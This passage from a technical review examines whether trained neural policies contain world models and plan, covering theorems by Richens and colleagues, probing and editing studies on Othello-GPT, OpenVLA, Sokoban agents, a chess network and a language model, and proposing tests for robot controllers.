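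A variable that never changes the best decision, such as the length of the balanced pole, cannot be inferred from these choices. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is a bigger restriction for robotics. This assumption rules out Markov decision processes, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof could be extended.

### Reading transition probabilities from an agent's choices

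A later theorem does cover actions that change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models* (also titled *General agents need world models*), make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the state fully and acts deterministically.
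- The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as eventually reaching one state and then moving to another at the next step, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For each of these goals, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

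|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.024 for n = 1,001. With P = 0.01 and n = 101, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent could therefore meet these conditions without having learned about rare events.

To obtain the estimate, researchers give the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot slips with probability 0.3 when it steps onto a patch of ice:

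1. Ask the robot to step onto the ice ten times, returning each time, and either slip at most r times or slip more than r times.
2. Require a different first action for each option, so that the robot's first action reveals which one it has chosen.
3. Raise r from 0 to 10 and note when the robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r".

The chance of at most two slips is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so an optimal robot switches at r = 3. From this the researchers can infer that the slip probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More steps onto the ice would narrow the range. An imperfect robot may switch slightly early or late, so the bound depends on δ.

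These goals can cover any action in any state, so the recovered model includes actions that the robot would otherwise never take. But Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

They also prove that the result fails for agents with very short horizons. If every goal has to be met at the very next step, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely that action is to succeed. An agent can therefore be optimal for all such goals even though its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability.

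In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on increasing amounts of random experience. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents mastered goals of greater depth n.

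Friction is hidden, so an adaptive policy violates the assumption of full observation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to hidden states and random policies when δ is below 1/2, but the goals still refer to the true states, and nothing penalizes the agent for taking a long time. The agent can therefore move at random after its first action and still do as well as possible on the goals used in the proof, provided it correctly judges which of two goals is more likely to be met. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals refer only to its observations could be optimal without having learned the underlying transitions.

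### Whether a domain-randomized controller qualifies

| Condition in Richens and colleagues' theorem | Typical walking or pushing controller |
|---|---|
| Many different goals as inputs | One task, sometimes with an adjustable speed or target |
| Goals made of several sub-goals | One target at a time |
| Every state reachable from every other | Often no way to recover from a fall |
| Full observation | Friction, mass and other parameters hidden |
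| Near-best success on every goal | Success measured only on the training task |

OpenAI's robot hand comes closer than most policies to meeting the theorems' conditions, because it receives a target orientation and can reach dozens of targets in a row. But it receives only one target at a time, so n is 1 and the bound places no limit on the error. The short-horizon result doesn't apply either, because it covers only goals due at the next step. The theorems therefore don't settle whether such a policy must contain a model.

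Domain randomization looks more like the setting Richens and Everitt studied, since they count changes to the transition rule as interventions. But a controller's actions do affect its environment, and a simulator that varies friction and mass covers only a few of the interventions their theorem requires. Neither theorem shows whether these controllers contain a world model.

Researchers could apply the procedure directly to an adaptive policy that accepts many goals. They would let the policy handle an object for a while, copy its memory state, and give it either-or goals from that state. If the recovered probabilities differed correctly between high- and low-friction objects, the weights and memory together would determine a model of the current environment.

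### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers went from a probe to an intervention. It is a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from only the list of moves so far. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), nonlinear probes recovered the board state from its activations with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly. The researchers then edited the activations to correspond to a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match. Richens and Everitt note that this worked even for boards outside the training distribution.

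*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. They had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The code for a black disc therefore flips at every turn, and a linear probe fitted to all turns misses it, just as a linear probe can miss friction when fitted to all phases of a stride. Linear probes succeeded when discs were labelled relative to the player about to move, and simple linear edits were enough to change the predicted moves.

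*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a single-layer version of the network. One layer has little capacity to replay a game move by move, so being able to decode the board doesn't imply that the network simulates the game that way.

The edits are good evidence that the encoded board determines Othello-GPT's predictions. There is also some evidence that the network computes the results of moves, because its input never includes the resulting board. When researchers append a legal move to the list of moves, the network has to update its encoding of the board, and they can check the update with a probe. A robot's sensors measure the result of each action, so its policy has less need to compute that result.

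### Accurate prediction without the underlying law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the law behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented by a list of the positions of its planets and sun. It predicted the next positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

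Under Newton's law of gravity, the force on a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict this force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

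The force test may have been harder than Vafa and colleagues intended, because a planet's own mass doesn't affect its acceleration towards the sun. The simulation also left out the pull of planets on one another, so a planet's mass could be inferred only from a slight movement of the sun. Jupiter moves our sun by about 0.005 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), but the training data recorded positions in steps of about 0.014 units. The transformer therefore probably couldn't infer the masses, which the comparison model received as inputs. The missing masses wouldn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the transformer could calculate from the positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the reason for the failure as unclear.

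Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello and on a walk along a line of five positions. They gave each board or position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few examples, and examined their predictions for new sequences of moves. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for sequences that lead to different boards. The table compares networks trained only on the labels with networks first trained to predict moves. A score of 1 is perfect.

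| Network and task | Same answer for the same state | Different answers for different states |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, line | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 |
| Transformer, line | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |

Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer worse at telling boards apart and no more consistent about them, even though about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, its incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the true ones. The networks had kept the distinctions that their training task required, like a walking policy that stores only whether friction is above or below a threshold.

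These findings are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT, because a network can use an encoding of the board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something new. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so poor performance afterwards could reflect how the network learns from a few examples as well as what it had learned before. The findings don't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues either, because it concerns agents that achieve many multi-step goals, whereas these networks were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

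### Robot policies that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) claim that OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, contains an internal world model. They recorded its activations over 400 episodes of simulated tasks and trained probes to predict how the embedding of the scene (the list of numbers that represents the image inside the model) would change over the next K steps.

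| Steps ahead (K) | R² of the best probe, across four sets of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 to 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.52 to 0.67 |

Probes on the activations consistently did better than probes on the current embedding alone. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA itself encodes how states change, and that the result isn't just due to what the probes learned.

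The activations may only encode the present scene in a more usable form. Episodes of the same task tend to follow similar paths, so the arm's current position and its stage in the task would predict much of its position 30 steps later. A stronger baseline would also receive the arm's position, the instruction and the next action.

The larger problem is that the probes never receive an action as an input, and each recorded scene has only one continuation. When the action depends on the situation, as with the puck, an encoding of the situation is enough to predict what follows. The results therefore show that OpenVLA's activations carry information about where an episode is heading, but not that the model could predict the effects of a different action. Molinari and colleagues also did not intervene on the activations, because they had averaged them over the whole image.

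OpenVLA also provides little evidence about beliefs in memory, because it does not receive past steps and so cannot infer an object's mass from how the object has moved. *PDRVLA* (2026) cites an analysis in which several VLAs encoded objects' physical properties only weakly and adapted unreliably when an object's mass changed.

There is better evidence that some encoded concepts affect what VLAs do. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) activated internal concepts such as "slow", and the robot arm moved more slowly. The experiment did not test whether the model predicts how slower movement would affect the objects around the arm.

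Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that there are representations from which a linear probe can recover how a physical quantity would change under a proposed sequence of actions. Their proof does not establish whether training produces such representations.

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes training a new predictive model on the embeddings from a VLA's frozen image encoder, and suggests that success would mean VLAs carry a usable model of the world's dynamics. But the new model would learn those dynamics from its own training data, so success would show only that the embeddings contain enough information about the scene to make prediction possible. To attribute the prediction to the VLA, researchers would need to supply different actions for the same scene and find the correct outcome of each already encoded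 in the VLA's activations.

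## Whether a policy that holds such beliefs also plans

Suppose two robot arms must each push a puck so that it stops on a mark 1 m away. Both arms use the same recurrent network to estimate the friction coefficient μ from a few practice pushes. One arm has a lookup controller, which converts the estimate directly into a launch speed using a rule it learned in training. The other has a simulating controller, which calculates how far the puck would slide at each of many candidate speeds and picks the speed that brings it closest to the mark. Only the simulating controller plans, because it evaluates possible actions before choosing one.

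A friction probe gives the same score on both arms because it reads the same memory. Editing the memory doesn't distinguish them either, since changing the encoded friction from 0.2 to 0.4 makes both controllers raise the launch speed from 2.0 to 2.8 m/s. Only the first two of the four world-model claims are true of the lookup controller, but all four are true of the simulating controller, including the claim that it makes correct predictions for pushes it would not make.

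### Tests that separate the two controllers

The table shows how the controllers would respond to four more tests on a surface with μ = 0.2. In the last two, a wall blocks the direct route, so the arm has to push the puck twice to get around it.

| Test | Lookup controller | Simulating controller |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reward after the friction estimate has formed, so that the puck must pass the mark at 1 m/s | Still pushes at 2.0 m/s | Pushes at 2.2 m/s |
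| Allow more computation before the push | Makes the same push | Tries more speeds and gets closer to the mark |
| Decode the second push before the first | Works only if the present situation makes the second push predictable | Works because the controller has already chosen the second push |
| Edit the decoded second push | No effect | The puck takes a different route |

The reward test requires a kind of reward that training did not include. A controller trained with marks at many distances could learn a single rule that covers both friction and distance, and would then respond correctly to a moved mark without planning. A policy that does plan may still fail the test, either because it has no input that indicates the new reward or because training fixed how it scores outcomes.

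Extra computation helps the simulating controller because it can try more closely spaced speeds. If it has time to try speeds only at intervals of 0.3 m/s, its best candidate may be 0.15 m/s too fast, which sends the puck about 16 cm past the mark. With ten times as long, it can use intervals of 0.03 m/s and overshoot by at most 1.5 cm. But waiting may also improve an adaptive policy's friction estimate, which would help the lookup controller too. Researchers should therefore check that the decoded friction stays the same during the extra steps.

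Decoding a future action is weak evidence of planning by itself. If the lookup controller always follows a left push with a right push, a probe can predict the second push from the first. A route in memory may also be a record of where the agent has been, as it may have been in the memory transplanted between blind navigation agents. The probe should at least predict actions better than a baseline that uses only the current observation and the friction estimate. Evidence of routes that the controller considered and rejected would be more convincing.

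### Sokoban agents trained without a model

The best evidence that a policy can learn to plan without an explicit model comes from the box-pushing game Sokoban. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so one early mistake can make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the game with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a model or a search procedure. The network's memory consists of three LSTM layers, each arranged as a grid that matches the board. The network updates all three layers three times before every move.

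Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from limited data and make good use of extra thinking time. After a billion training steps, their network solved 99% of new levels. A large memoryless network solved 96%, a network built to run forward simulations solved 84%, and an LSTM without the grid layout solved 74%.

Very good learned reactions might explain these success rates, since even the memoryless network solved nearly all the levels. In a more informative test, the researchers gave the agent thinking time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept updating its memory. The whole board is visible, so the extra steps brought no new information, but performance on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler LSTM without the grid layout did not improve.

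*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* looked for the plans themselves in a network of the same design. It defines planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. For every square, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory held for that square.

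These probes did far better than probes fitted to the same part of the board. They were too small to work out a route themselves, so the network must have computed most of it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded routes predicted its later moves steadily better.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's memory to indicate that the agent, or a box, would never use the short route and would start along the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

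| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe edits | Agent's route: random edits | Box's route: probe edits | Box's route: random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate designs would. The researchers also reapplied the edit to the short route at every step. This may have acted like a wall, which a purely reactive agent would also walk around. In the paper's examples, however, the decoded plan switched to the long route after the edit, which is harder to explain as a reaction to a wall.

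The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less systematic. It consists mainly of examples in which the network replaces a decoded route that turns out to be blocked or inefficient.

### Thinking time and the circuits behind the plans

In their 2024 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which means generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Together with the edits described earlier, this is good evidence that the policy has a plan.

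Six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early. Extra time therefore seems to help by preventing a greedy move that blocks the rest of the solution.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these cycles began in the first five steps of a level. They argue that training favoured the cycles because the extra steps give the network time to improve its plan. The decoded plan improved by 0.96 points of F1 score per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at other times. But plans were worse when cycles began (51% against 68%), so they had more room to improve.

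Replacing the cycles with thinking steps is a better test. Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, so the cycles apparently gave it little beyond time to think.

The team could not find a representation of each plan's value and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly. A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network builds its plans. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. In 59 of them, high activity on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

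Clearing what these 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

The network builds a route in four stages:

1. The image of the board activates short pieces of route beside boxes, targets and the agent.
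2. Learned weights extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and removes it.
4. Where two routes conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

The weights in the second stage encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a transition model. To test the fourth stage, the researchers removed the connections between two directions in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different starting points.

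These results come closer to showing search, because the network holds competing routes and selects one. However, it tends to select the first route to connect a box to a target, not the one with the highest predicted reward. This usually favours shorter routes, because the network extends every route at a limited speed. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The label fits only if this competition between routes counts as evaluating them.

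The work on circuits also shows a limitation of probes, since the earlier probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. Directly editing the path channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements. The best-case edits with the earlier probes did so in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

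A network can also look ahead without any memory. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the program's usual search. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly so that the best move changed, then copied the network's activations on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at a time.

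The player's next move after the opponent's reply was especially important. In one layer, replacing the activation on that move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activation on the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered them by only 0.55 on average. A simple probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line of play.

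Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so these figures don't show how often the network looks ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead. Even a network that looks ahead may therefore choose a move for other reasons.

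### Maps and plans in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* decoded both a map and a plan from OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid as text and chose one move at a time towards a goal. A small neural network classified the grid's cells from the model's activations with about 70% accuracy. Its accuracy peaked at 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe reached 39.1%. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

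The researchers compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of all moves and 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They suggest that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map. But slightly more moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so a mistake can easily match an inaccurate map by chance. Comparing the moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how often this happens.

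The test for plans used a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at three positions in the text. The decoder identified the next move 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

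The study controlled in two ways for the possibility that the decoder was working out the route itself. The decoder had to predict all the moves at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. The researchers also tried decoders of different sizes, and the largest was not consistently the best.

Neither control rules out that the decoder's accuracy comes from the agent's habit of continuing in the same direction. Suppose the decoder identifies the first move 41.5% of the time and predicts the same direction for every later move. If the agent continues in the same direction 60% of the time at each step, the decoder will get all five moves right in about 5% of cases, close to the 7.3% measured. A baseline that repeats the first move would show how much of the remaining accuracy reflects a plan. The written reasoning may also reveal the next move, so the score after reasoning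 should be compared with a baseline fitted to the text.

The researchers also replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer changed the model's move in 0 of 456 tests. Replacing them in every layer at once did change the move, but this is close to replacing the input or the output. The experiments therefore don't show that the model acts on the decoded map or plan.

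### What would have to be tested on robots

The Sokoban network forms plans, but it has no hidden parameter to infer, because the board is fully visible and the rules never change. The language model also had a fully visible grid. The robot hand from OpenAI and the walking robot from Siekmann and colleagues did have hidden parameters, but the researchers probed their memories for those parameters and not for future actions. Solving the Rubik's cube doesn't show that the hand's policy plans, because an ordinary solver program chose the moves.

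The Sokoban results may not apply to these robots. Their policies use LSTMs without a grid layout, like the network that gained nothing from extra thinking time in the study by Guez and colleagues. A walking robot also can't pause mid-stride for extra computation. Probes for its future actions would need a stronger baseline because walking is repetitive. Stride phase and floor friction might be enough to predict the motor commands a whole stride ahead.

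Varied training could still produce planning in robots. A policy that faces too many combinations of terrain, payload and friction to memorize a response to each could handle new ones by predicting the results of its actions. The Sokoban network developed part of a transition model because doing so helped it earn reward, although nobody trained it to predict anything about the board.

But a policy can also handle new combinations without planning if the best response changes smoothly with the parameters. The lookup controller can cover every friction value μ and distance d with the single rule v = √(2μgd). In Sokoban, moving one wall can reverse the best first move, so no such simple rule exists. Adjusting a grip or a stride to friction is more like pushing the puck than solving Sokoban, and frequent sensor readings let the robot correct small mistakes, so a learned reaction to an estimate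 may be enough for these tasks.

In Rapid motor adaptation, a memoryless policy working from an estimated code for the environment did nearly as well as the teacher that received the true parameters. This shows that a policy can adapt well without building up a plan over several steps. The policy may still look ahead, since the chess network does so without memory.

A network can also plan early and only look up the result when it acts, as Fang and Rajan's transformer seems to do by tagging the route back from a goal. Testing the network only when it acts could miss this planning.

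A version of Sokoban with a hidden rule would be a useful intermediate step. In half the levels, boxes would slide until they hit something, and the agent could discover this only by pushing one. If the network plans using what it has inferred, the first push should change the decoded routes of every box, including those it has not touched. Replacing the agent's memory state with one from a level where boxes don't slide should change the routes back.

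For a walking robot, researchers could use terrain with a short, steep route and a long, flat one, where the steep route is passable only with good grip. They could pause the simulation before the robot reaches the fork, run the network for extra steps on the same observation, and try to decode the footholds it will use later. If editing the encoded footholds changed the robot's route but left the encoded friction unchanged, that would be evidence of a plan separate from the belief about friction. The researchers would need to test this on new layouts, because a robot that always faced the same fork could learn, without planning, to take the long route whenever the floor was slippery.
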